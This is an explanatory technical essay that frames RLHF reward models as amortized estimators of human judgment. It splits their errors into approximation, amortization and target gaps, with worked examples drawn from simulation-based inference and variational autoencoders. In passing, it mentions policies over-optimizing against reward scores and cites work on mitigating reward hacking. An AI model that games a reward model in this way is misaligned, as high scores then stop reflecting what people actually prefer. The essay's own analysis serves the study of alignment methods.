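# Reward models as amortized estimators of human judgment, and where they fail

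## Reward models and amortized inference

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on a limited set of human judgments to predict which responses people prefer, then use it to score any number of new responses without collecting a human judgment for each one. Reward models are a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

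In statistics, amortized inference means training one network to answer a whole class of inference problems instead of solving each from scratch. A reward model does something similar with human judgment. The comparison is useful because statisticians have studied how amortized networks fail and how to check them. Reward models sometimes give high scores to responses that people would reject. Different researchers attribute these errors to using one network for all inputs, to the labels and the assumptions made about them, and to optimizing against the score.

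### Why people cannot score everything

In reinforcement learning, a program called the policy makes many attempts at a task, receives a number called the reward for each, and changes to increase its reward. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward, but no formula can score how helpful a written answer is. A person could grade every attempt, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In the paper's experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, people judged less than 1% of what the program did, and a network fitted to those judgments supplied the rewards.

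The numbers for language models are just as lopsided. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts using 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, which took labelers thousands of hours. Reinforcement learning then ran for a million episodes, each one summary written and scored. Grading those summaries by hand would have taken roughly fifteen times as many judgments as the dataset held, and a second run with different settings would have needed as many again. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. About 40 hired contractors ranked its training outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

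Labelers usually compare responses rather than grade them one at a time. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains, and just as useful for learning people's preferences. Their contractors watched two clips, each a second or two long, and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a labeler who ranks nine responses produces 36 comparisons after reading the prompt once. Because comparisons from the same prompt are far from independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs together, so they had to keep each prompt's pairs together in training.

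The judgments are also noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, noted that such comparisons lack "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the two outputs are similar.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength, a positive number, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how the usual form follows: write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide through, and only the difference in scores remains. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′,

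P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The scores r come from a language model with its last layer replaced. In place of a prediction of the next word, the new layer gives a single number. Training adjusts the whole network to make the cross-entropy loss small. For one comparison, in which the labeler preferred y_w and rejected y_l, that loss is

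−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

The loss is near zero when the reward model gives high probability to the labeler's choice, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose the model scores one response 1.5 and another 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will pick the first response 73% of the time. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeler picks the first response, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeler picks the second. A label for the first response widens the difference between the scores, and a label for the second narrows it. The size of the gradient with respect to the difference is the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If 100 people judge this pair and 73 of them pick the first response, the gradients cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73)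 and the scores stay where they are. The fitted difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds, here 73 to 27, that people prefer one response to the other.

However, nobody collects 100 labels per pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one. The network can produce an estimate like "73%" only by pooling single labels from many pairs that it treats as similar, so its estimate for any one pair depends on which others it groups with that pair.

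The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5, and a single score means nothing by itself. The loss does not determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another, because labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by hand, shifting all scores until the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The formula also implies that labelers almost never err when the gap in quality is large. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random.

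A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the pairs for which it predicted 73%, for example, labelers should have picked the favored response about 73% of the time. Accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of pairs on which the model favors the response the labeler chose. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group, close to the rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

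### How the scores are used

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The language model itself doesn't change. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies this method to software agents that have done damage on a computer. The system uses a reward model fitted to human preferences to choose the best of several candidate plans for remedying the damage.

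Reinforcement learning goes further and alters the language model itself, so that it writes high-scoring responses in the first place. Developers rarely let it chase the score alone. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximize is

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained gives to response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a policy whose every response is ten times as probable as it was under the starting model has moved ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

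Best-of-n selection also shifts the distribution of responses. Stiennon and colleagues compute the shift as ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.2 nats for the best of 8 and only 5.2 for the best of 512. Their two final reinforcement learning policies were 18 and 14 nats from where they started. They penalized this shift partly to keep the policy's responses similar to those the reward model saw in training, since a policy that optimizes too hard against the scores produces responses that people like less.

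When a program can check the answer, as with unit tests for code or known solutions in mathematics, developers can use that check as the reward instead of a learned model. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) see a place for learned models where no such check exists or where it comes too late to guide the intermediate steps. They also describe using reward models to filter the text on which developers train the next model. Many newer reward models are generative, meaning they write a critique or work through a list of criteria before giving a verdict. This takes more computation per judgment, and *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) is devoted to reducing it by compressing the written reasoning.

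### Amortized inference

Inference here means working backwards from data to the unknown quantities that produced them. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Simulation-Based Inference* with a thrown ball. A simulator takes the angle of the throw and returns how far away the ball lands. The force is always the same, but a random tailwind and some measurement error make the returned distance vary between throws at the same angle. The task is to infer the angle of a throw from its landing distance of 13 meters.

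A ball that lands at 13 meters could have been thrown at a low angle or a high one, while any angle in between would have sent it too far. The answer should therefore give a probability for every angle instead of picking one. Statisticians call these probabilities the posterior, which is what one should believe about the unknown after seeing the data. Here the posterior has two peaks, one at a low angle and one at a high angle. By Bayes' theorem, it is proportional to the prior (how plausible each angle was beforehand) times the likelihood (how probable 13 meters is given that angle).

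Traditional methods find the posterior by working on this one distance until the answer is good enough. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves from one candidate angle to the next, using a rule based on the likelihood so that it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational inference treats the task as optimization. It takes a simple family of curves, such as bell curves, and adjusts the center and width until the curve is as close to the posterior as the family allows, usually measured by KL divergence. MCMC has the better guarantees, since its samples become exact in the long run. But it "always performs inference from scratch for each new dataset", as *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) puts it, and so does variational inference in this form, so both would have to start over for a ball that lands at 15 meters.

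Deistler and colleagues train a network in advance. They draw 1,000 angles from the prior and run the simulator once on each to get a distance. They then train the network on these 1,000 pairs to take a distance and return a probability distribution over angles. The loss is −log q(θ|x), where q(θ|x) is the probability density the network assigns to the true angle θ given the distance x. Minimizing the average loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the true posterior and the network's distribution, averaged over the distances the simulator produces. After training, they enter distances of 13, 15 and 16 meters, and the network returns a posterior for each in a single pass. The posterior for 13 meters correctly has both peaks. Inferring a simulator's parameters from data this way is called simulation-based inference.

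The word "amortized" comes from bookkeeping, where it means spreading a cost over time. *From Mice to Trains* (2026), a study of inference on network data, reports that training a neural network for a small test problem took 38.85 minutes. The trained network then processed 500 test datasets in 0.92 seconds, while MCMC took 33 minutes, or about four seconds per dataset. At these rates, the neural network takes less total time than MCMC, including training, after about 590 datasets, and each additional dataset adds only about two milliseconds.

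When simulations take more computing, training a network saves computing after far fewer analyses. Hough and Bloom (2026), in *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries*, study pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. Analyzing one pair in detail by sampling takes hundreds of processor hours or more, and surveys have found hundreds of thousands of pairs. Generating the training set for their network took about as much computing as a traditional analysis of one pair.

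The variational autoencoder uses the same idea. It is a network that learns to compress data such as images into a few hidden numbers and to reconstruct the data from them. Its first half, the encoder, takes an image and returns the mean and variance of an approximate posterior over those numbers. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) calls the encoder a classic example of an inference network. Without it, the mean and variance would have to be fitted separately for every image.

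Calibration applies to these networks in a slightly different form. To check it, researchers can draw new angles, simulate the throws, and have the network produce a region for each throw that should contain the angle with 90% probability. Over many throws, about 90% of the regions should contain the true angle. Hough and Bloom ran checks of this kind on nearly 5,000 simulated star systems held out of training, and their network passed. This result covers data like the simulated data, but Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) warn in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* that accuracy degrades when new data are generated differently from the training data.

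### The parallel

In RLHF, asking people plays the role of MCMC, and the reward model plays the role of the fast network. Putting more human effort into comparing a pair of responses gives a better answer. When Stiennon and colleagues used the majority view of three labelers instead of one labeler's view, agreement with the researchers' own judgment rose from 72% to 77%. But that effort only gives an answer for that pair. With a reward model, developers collect human judgments once, fit a network to them, and use it to get an estimate for each new response in one pass. Both networks are also trained with the same form of loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what actually happened, whether that was a throwing angle or a labeler's choice.

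This is an analogy, and others have used the term just as loosely. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a short correct answer from a well-trained model as amortized inference, because the compute-intensive deliberation took place during training, but notes in a footnote that the strict Bayesian meaning is narrower. An ordinary reward model doesn't meet the strict definition either, because it returns a single score rather than a posterior over possible scores.

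The two cases also differ in how reliable the training labels are and how easy it is to get more of them. A simulated throw comes with its true angle because someone chose the angle before running the simulation. Generating more throws takes only computing time, and the network in *From Mice to Trains* trained on 480,000 simulated datasets. A human comparison comes with one person's opinion, which a second person will contradict more than a quarter of the time, and each additional comparison costs wages. Training also changes a policy's responses specifically to raise the reward model's score, while stars don't change in response to the network that measures them.

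## Splitting a reward model's error into three parts

An amortized network can give a poor answer because it learned badly or because the form its answers must take cannot fit the truth. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) shows how to measure these two causes separately. The method carries over to reward models, but they have a third source of error, because human labels can differ from the judgment that developers wanted.

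### The two gaps in an autoencoder

The encoder of a variational autoencoder takes an image x and returns q(z|x), an approximate posterior over the hidden numbers z. Usually q is a separate bell curve for each hidden number, while the true posterior p(z|x) can have any shape. Training relies on a quantity called the evidence lower bound, L[q], which is the average of log[p(x,z)/q(z|x)] over values of z drawn from q. For every q,

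log p(x) = L[q] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

The left side does not depend on q, so raising L[q] lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. An optimizer can therefore bring q closer to the true posterior without computing it.

Let q* be the best distribution in the chosen family for one particular image. Cremer and colleagues call the whole shortfall, log p(x) − L[q], the inference gap, and split it by adding and subtracting L[q*]:

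- inference gap = approximation gap + amortization gap
- approximation gap = log p(x) − L[q*] = KL(q* ‖ p)
- amortization gap = L[q*] − L[q] = KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)

The approximation gap is the error of the best answer the family can express. The amortization gap is the extra error from using the shared network's answer instead, and neither gap can be negative.

A single bell curve cannot match both peaks of the posterior for the 13-meter throw, so even the best bell curve leaves an approximation gap. If a network trained on many distances returns a worse bell curve than the best one for 13 meters, the difference is the amortization gap. A network that is too small or trained too briefly adds to this gap. In other parts of machine learning, "approximation error" often means the error from too small a network, which here is part of the amortization gap.

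To find q*, Cremer and colleagues ignored the encoder and optimized a mean and variance separately for each image. They started from the prior, compared results every 100 steps, and stopped after ten comparisons in a row without improvement. They also needed log p(x), which has no exact formula here, so they estimated it with the higher of two lower bounds. One of these used 100 sampling chains per image, each with 10,000 intermediate distributions. Because the per-image optimization took so much computation, they ran it on only 1,000 images from each of two simpler datasets and 100 from a harder one. The amortization gap was often larger than the approximation gap.

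Using one network for every input does not have to reduce accuracy. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) gives a toy problem in which the best decision for an input X is always X². Anyone who knows that rule gets the exact optimum for every input without solving the problem again. The paper cites a 1973 proof that such a rule exists under mild conditions. An amortization gap appears because a trained network only approximates the ideal rule, so a better network or more data can in principle remove it, whereas removing an approximation gap requires a different form of answer.

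### The same split for a reward model

For a reward model, the truth to approximate is the rate at which people prefer one response to another. The family is every set of rates that Bradley-Terry scores can produce. The best answer for one prompt is the set of scores you would get by fitting only to many fresh human labels on that prompt's responses.

A single pair of responses has no approximation gap, because two scores can always differ by ln[p/(1−p)], the difference that corresponds to a preference rate p between 0 and 1. For a rate of 70%, that difference is 0.85. A third response adds a constraint, because the score difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. K responses have K−1 free score differences but K(K−1)/2 preference rates, so with nine responses, eight differences have to account for 36 rates.

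*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) proves that a reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent some preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all at the same rate. The three score differences must be equal and add up to zero, so each is zero and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the true rate is 70%, the approximation gap totals 0.25 nats over the three pairs, and more training data cannot reduce it.

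An invented example without a cycle shows both gaps. People prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 62%. A 70% rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85, so the first two rates would put A ahead of C by 1.69, which implies a rate of 84%. No set of scores can match all three rates. With the pairs weighted equally, the best fit scores A, B and C at about 0.90, 0.45 and 0. Suppose the actual reward model scores them at 1.4, 1.2 and 0.

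| | People | Best Bradley-Terry fit | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 61% | 55% |
| B over C | 70% | 61% | 77% |
| A over C | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| KL from people's rates, summed | 0 | 0.054 nats | 0.148 nats |

For each pair, the KL divergence from the human rate p to a predicted rate q is p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln[(1−p)/(1−q)]. The reward model predicts 55% for A over B, which gives a divergence of 0.047 nats. Over all three pairs, its error is 0.148 nats, of which 0.054 is the approximation gap and 0.094 is the amortization gap.

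If each response is compared once with each of the other two, the best fit gives every response the same average number of wins as people's rates do. For A, people's rates give 0.70 + 0.62 = 1.32 wins, and the fitted rates give 0.61 + 0.71 = 1.32. Because these totals match, the amortization gap equals the KL divergence from the best fit's rates to the reward model's rates, which is again 0.094 nats. This makes the gap easier to interpret than in Cremer and colleagues' version, where it is only a difference between two divergences.

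The split applies to the prompt as a whole and can mislead on a single pair. For B over C, the reward model's 77% is closer to the human 70% than the best fit's 61% is. The choice of unit also affects how much of the error is attributed to the network. If the three pairs were treated as separate problems, each would have a perfect fit, and the full 0.148 nats would count as amortization gap.

### What it costs to measure

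Cremer and colleagues could find the best answer for an image with computing time alone, but finding it for a prompt requires new human labels, since a reward model may have fitted the quirks of the labels it trained on. With 100 labels on one pair, the 95% margin of error around a rate of 70% is about nine percentage points. Narrowing it to five points takes about 320 labels per pair, or nearly 1,000 for the three pairs in the example.

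Too few labels also make the error look larger than it is. Observed rates vary randomly around the true ones, and the reward model's predictions don't vary with them, so the measured divergence rises. With 100 labels per pair, this adds about 0.015 nats on average to the example's 0.148. With five labels per pair, it adds about 0.36 nats, more than twice the error being measured. Developers therefore can't measure the gap for any single prompt using ordinary preference datasets, which often have one label per pair. But they can measure it on a small sample of prompts, much as Cremer and colleagues did with images.

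### The target gap

The target gap is the difference between the labels people gave and the judgment the reward model was meant to capture. A reward model could exactly match the rates at which its labelers chose each response and still be wrong, if they chose in haste or lacked the expertise to spot an error. The term is not standard, and the closest concept in statistics is misspecification, where the assumed model of how the data arose is wrong.

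An autoencoder has no such gap in its inference problem. Its decoder, the half that reconstructs the image, defines the true posterior, so that posterior doesn't have to match any outside judgment. Simulation-based inference does have this gap when the simulator is wrong about the world, but *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) sets it aside by assuming that the simulator describes the real process accurately.

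*CleanRM* (2026) contains a formula for one simple kind of target gap. It assumes that each comparison has a correct answer and that the recorded label is the opposite with probability ρ. The expected training loss is then

ℓ_clean + ρ(ℓ_noisy − ℓ_clean),

where ℓ_clean is the loss on the correct label and ℓ_noisy the loss on the flipped one. A model that gives 73% to the correct response has losses of 0.31 and 1.31. If one label in five is flipped, its expected loss is 0.51. The model can lower this loss by raising its prediction to 80%, but going higher makes the loss worse, even though the correct answer is certain. More labels with the same error rate only make the model settle on 80% more precisely.

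Assuming one correct answer makes more sense for factual questions than for matters of taste. If 80% of people prefer one response and the rest really prefer the other, 80% is the right prediction and there is no error to remove.

The approximation and amortization gaps sum exactly to the error against the labels, but the target gap does not add to them in the same way. Suppose that, after checking the facts, people would prefer A to B only 55% of the time instead of the recorded 70%. The divergence from the intended rate to the labeled rate is 0.050 nats. The reward model in the example predicts 55% for this pair, so it matches the intended judgment, but only by accident, because its error relative to the labels cancels the error in the labels. On another pair the two errors could compound. The target gap therefore has to be measured separately, and collecting more labels of the same kind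 cannot measure it.

*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) also adds a term to the two-gap split. It studies networks that learn to reproduce Gaussian process inference, a standard statistical method for fitting curves to data. In the exact method, the uncertainty at a new location depends on where earlier measurements were taken, not on the values measured. The networks let those values affect their uncertainty estimates, and Young's bound on the resulting error does not shrink to zero as measurements accumulate. The other two costs come from compressing the data into a fixed-size summary and from sharing one encoder. Young found that changing how the network combines data points could make the amortization gap shrink faster. The extra term is different from a target gap, but both can persist despite more data of the same kind.

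### Neural ratio estimation

The closest formal match to a reward model in simulation-based inference is neural ratio estimation, which trains a classifier instead of a network that returns a posterior directly. For the thrown ball, the classifier takes an angle and a distance and predicts whether they come from the same throw. Mismatched examples are easy to make by randomly pairing angles and distances from across the training set, as *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) describes.

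The classifier's output before the final σ is called the logit, and it is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine. With equal numbers of genuine and mismatched pairs, Hermans and colleagues show that the best possible classifier has

logit = log[p(x|θ)/p(x)],

where θ is the angle and x the distance. By Bayes' theorem, this is also the logarithm of how much more probable the angle is once the distance is known. Multiplying the prior by that ratio gives the posterior.

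Durkan, Murray and Papamakarios (2020), in *On Contrastive Learning for Likelihood-free Inference*, describe an equivalent task that looks even more like a human comparison. The classifier sees one distance and two angles, θ₁ and θ₀, and must pick the angle that produced the distance. It scores each angle with a network f, and

P(θ₁ produced x) = σ(f(θ₁,x) − f(θ₀,x)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the distance as the prompt and the angles as the responses, and the training loss is the same. Suppose that learning the distance makes one angle four times as probable as it was before and another a tenth as probable as it was. The odds are then 40 to 1, so an ideal classifier picks the first angle with 97.6% confidence. Its scores for the two angles differ by ln 40, or about 3.7.

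*DPDP* (2026), a paper on planning methods for reinforcement learning, uses the same kind of ratio as a reward. If preferred actions come from one distribution and rejected actions from another, the reward is the log of the ratio of their densities, plus an offset that depends only on the situation. An action gets a high reward if it is much more common among preferred actions than among rejected ones. In ordinary RLHF, both responses usually come from the same language model and a labeler then picks one, so the preferred and rejected responses are not independent draws and the reward does not have quite this meaning. The difference between two responses' rewards still estimates the log odds that a labeler picks one over the other.

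The offset is a problem in both fields. Durkan and colleagues' best f equals the log ratio plus an unknown c(x). This c(x) can be any function of x, because it cancels when the classifier compares two angles for the same distance. Miller, Weniger and Forré (2022), in *Contrastive Neural Ratio Estimation for Simulation-based Inference*, point out that the offset generally rules out a useful check, which weights simulated data by the estimated ratio and tests whether another classifier can tell the result from data simulated at a chosen parameter value. An arbitrary offset in the log ratio makes those weights arbitrary.

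Reward scores have the same freedom, since comparisons don't determine how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another. Miller and colleagues removed their offset by adding a class for the case where none of the angles produced the distance. A similar option might work for reward models. Labelers could reject both responses as below a fixed standard, which would have a score of zero. Under a Bradley-Terry-style formula, the chance of rejecting both would be 1/(1 + e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which falls if both scores rise together. Scores on different prompts would then be comparable to the extent that labelers applied the same standard to each.

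### Where the parallel breaks

Autoencoders and reward models measure error in opposite directions. If p is the truth and q is the model's answer, an encoder minimizes KL(q‖p), while a reward model minimizes KL(p‖q), as do the networks that return a posterior for the thrown ball. Minimizing KL(q‖p) penalizes a bell curve for covering angles that the true posterior rules out, so for the 13-meter throw the curve tends to fit one peak and miss the other. Minimizing KL(p‖q) penalizes missing either peak, so the curve spreads over both and over the impossible angles between them. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) reports experiments in which networks trained with KL(q‖p) tended to fit one peak even when they could represent several, while those trained with KL(p‖q) greatly overestimated the spread when limited to simple distributions.

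A reward model's answer for a single pair is one probability, which has no peaks to miss, but the direction of the KL divergence still matters when the model cannot distinguish two kinds of pair. Suppose people pick the favored response 99% of the time for one kind and 50% for the other, and the two are equally common. Minimizing KL(p‖q), as reward models do, gives the plain average, about 75%. Minimizing KL(q‖p) would average the log odds and give 91%. The 75% matches how often people choose the favored response overall but is far off for both kinds of pair. Because the directions differ, the sizes of the gaps in Cremer and colleagues' autoencoders also do not predict the sizes in reward models.

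Most reward models also lack a posterior. A prediction of 73% describes how divided people are, but it doesn't show whether the model has seen thousands of similar pairs or none. The gaps in the A-B-C example are therefore errors in predicted choice rates, rather than errors in a distribution over hidden quantities, as they would be in an autoencoder. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing the single score with a distribution over scores, for instance by training several models and measuring how much they disagree.

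Nobody can write down the human "likelihood", the probability of each choice given what a person values. For an autoencoder, a computer can evaluate p(x,z) at any z, which is how Cremer and colleagues ran their optimization for each image. A simulator's likelihood may also have no usable formula, but researchers can still choose an angle and observe the throws it produces. With people, they cannot set a response's true score and then observe the choices. The Bradley-Terry formula is an assumption used in place of the missing likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises reading it as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

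### Reward models built as amortized inference

Some researchers have built reward models that perform amortized inference in the strict sense, though none of this work appears to divide a reward model's error into the three gaps. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) comes closest. Its model takes as input up to 16 example comparisons that illustrate a preference, then compares a new pair of responses. It returns a Beta distribution over the probability that the first response is better. The difference between the two responses' scores sets the mean, as in Bradley-Terry, and a second output for each response sets the concentration, which is how tightly the distribution clusters around the mean. With a mean of 73%, a concentration of 10 gives a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and a concentration of 100 gives about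 4.

More examples raised the model's accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark from 60.5% to 70.8%. On moral dilemmas, its calibration error was lower than that of a language model acting as a judge. However, its confidence depends partly on the weight of a penalty in the training loss for moving away from a uniform prior. The penalty weakens as the number of examples grows. Hong and colleagues derive the output that minimizes this loss for a single comparison. With a penalty weight of 1 and one example, its mean is 67%, as Bayes' theorem gives for one label and a uniform prior. With 16 examples, the mean is 94%, as if 16 people had judged the pair and all agreed, though it still has only one label. Conflicting labels on pairs that the network treats as similar will pull the estimate down, so checking the stated confidence requires fresh labels.

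Other models infer hidden variables behind a judgment. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, use one encoder to infer how much aims such as safety and helpfulness matter for a prompt, and another to infer features of the response such as coherence. They train both by maximizing an evidence lower bound, as in a variational autoencoder. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the language model itself as the inference network. Cremer and colleagues' method should apply to such models fairly directly. A researcher could optimize the hidden variables for one prompt and compare the result with the encoder's estimate. This would measure how well the encoder performs inference under the assumed model of human judgment, but not whether people judge that way.

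Variational Preference Learning uses an encoder to infer each user's tastes from that user's past comparisons. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that this encoder can give users with different tastes nearly the same representation, so the reward model cannot tell them apart. This failure, called posterior collapse, also occurs in autoencoders.

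## The view that the error comes from sharing one network across all inputs

One explanation is that most reward-model errors are amortization errors. On this view, people's judgments are consistent enough to learn, and a score for each response can express them, but the network has learned them better for some kinds of input than for others. If so, larger networks and comparisons covering more kinds of prompts and responses would fix most errors, without a new preference formula or better labels.

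### Measurements on autoencoders

The best direct measurements come from Cremer and colleagues, who computed both gaps on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 3-bit CIFAR (photographs reduced to three bits per pixel). These are the average gaps in nats for training images, with a Gaussian distribution for each latent variable.

| | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization share |
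|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| 3-bit CIFAR | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

The shared encoder accounts for more of the error on harder images. Enlarging the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units each reduced the amortization gap from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST and from 1.34 to 1.11 on the digits. The total error on Fashion-MNIST fell by less, from 7.28 to 6.74 nats. The larger encoder was trained with a new decoder, and the approximation gap for that decoder's posteriors was 3.65 nats instead of 3.06.

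Another experiment trained very small encoders for one fixed decoder. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats with bell curves and 12.86 with a more flexible family of distributions, even though the approximation gap with bell curves was only 1.91 nats. The parameters that made the family more flexible had also made the encoder more powerful. The same confusion could arise with reward models. If a developer replaces the single score with a richer output and accuracy improves, the improvement may come from the added capacity rather than from fixing a flaw in the Bradley-Terry formula.

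An autoencoder's decoder trains together with its encoder and can learn to produce posteriors that bell curves fit well, which keeps the approximation gap small. Cremer and colleagues measured a gap of 3.90 nats with a decoder that had no hidden layers, 1.83 with two hidden layers and 1.63 with four. People's preferences do not adjust to suit a reward model, so approximation error could account for more of a reward model's total error.

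A larger encoder can also make inference worse on new images. Cremer and colleagues trained several models on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and measured the gaps on held-out images. The approximation gap was about the same as on the training images, but the encoders overfitted. A model with a larger encoder was clearly worse at inference on held-out images than one with a smaller encoder and a more flexible family, although both modeled the images about equally well.

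Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, tried instead to make the encoder smoother by adding random noise to its input during training, which pushes it to give similar answers for similar images. On held-out digits, the total inference gap fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats. It fell from 28.90 to 23.40 on object silhouettes, but rose slightly on handwritten characters, from 12.03 to 12.56. Overfitting by the encoder still counts as amortization error, but fixing it takes more data or a smoothness constraint, since a larger network can make it worse.

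### Rare inputs

Training minimizes the average loss, so each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If kind k makes up a share π_k of the comparisons and the model's excess loss on it is ε_k, the average excess is

π₁ε₁ + π₂ε₂ + π₃ε₃ + …

A reward model's excess loss is how far its loss is above the lowest possible value, which equals the KL divergence between people's preference rates and the model's predictions. If the average excess is only 0.001 nats, the excess on a kind of input that makes up 0.1% of the data could still be as high as 0.001/0.001 = 1 nat. When people prefer one response 90% of the time, an excess of 1 nat corresponds to a prediction of about 24%, so the model favors the wrong response. A test set of 10,000 comparisons would contain about ten such pairs, and getting all ten wrong would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

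This calculation gives the largest error that a low average permits. Training a network with limited capacity can also favor such errors. Suppose people pick the more detailed response 80% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 20% of the time on prompts that ask for a single word, which make up 0.1% of the data. If the network does not distinguish the two kinds of prompt, its best prediction for every prompt is 79.94%. The excess loss is then 0.83 nats on the single-word prompts and almost zero on the others, for an average of 0.0008 nats. Learning the distinction would lower the average loss by only that much, so a small network can usually reduce its loss more by refining its predictions on common prompts.

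Still, the data contain the information needed to correct the error. A larger network can learn the distinction without losing accuracy on other inputs, and a larger dataset has more examples to learn it from. A kind of input that makes up 0.1% of comparisons would appear about 65 times in the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues collected, and 26,000 times in a dataset of 26 million. Developers can also collect more comparisons of the rare kind or give them more weight in the loss. This matters most when a kind of input is rare in training but common in use, because the average training loss then understates how often the model will be wrong.

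### Inputs outside the training data

If a kind of input never occurs in training, its share π_k is zero, so its error drops out of the average. Many networks can then have the same training loss but give different answers on that kind of input. Which answer a network gives depends on its architecture, starting weights and optimization method. Together these determine its inductive bias, or tendency to extend patterns in some ways rather than others.

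Shu and colleagues' analysis of their smoothed encoder gives an exact example. Under simplifying assumptions, including unlimited capacity, the best such encoder gives a new image a weighted average of the answers for the training images, with more weight on the nearer ones. The weights add up to one no matter how far away the new image is, so an image unlike anything in training still gets an ordinary-looking answer.

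If a ball lands at 40 meters, farther than any simulated throw, MCMC with a formula for the likelihood would still find the posterior that the simulator implies, which would probably favor the angle that sends a ball farthest. This answer is wrong if someone threw the ball harder than the simulator assumes, but it has a definite meaning. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) calls such an estimate "wrong-yet-interpretable" because, with enough data, MCMC settles on the parameters that bring the assumed model as close as possible to the true process in KL divergence. A network trained on simulated throws has no such guarantee. According to *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), the network's output may reflect its training distribution and inductive biases, and may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

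Cannon, Ward and Schmon studied the effect of misspecification on these networks in 2022. *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) treated their poor performance under misspecification as established. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) compared a network's posteriors with those from MCMC. They were essentially equal when the simulator was right but differed considerably when it was wrong, and the network's answers gradually worsened as the simulator became less accurate.

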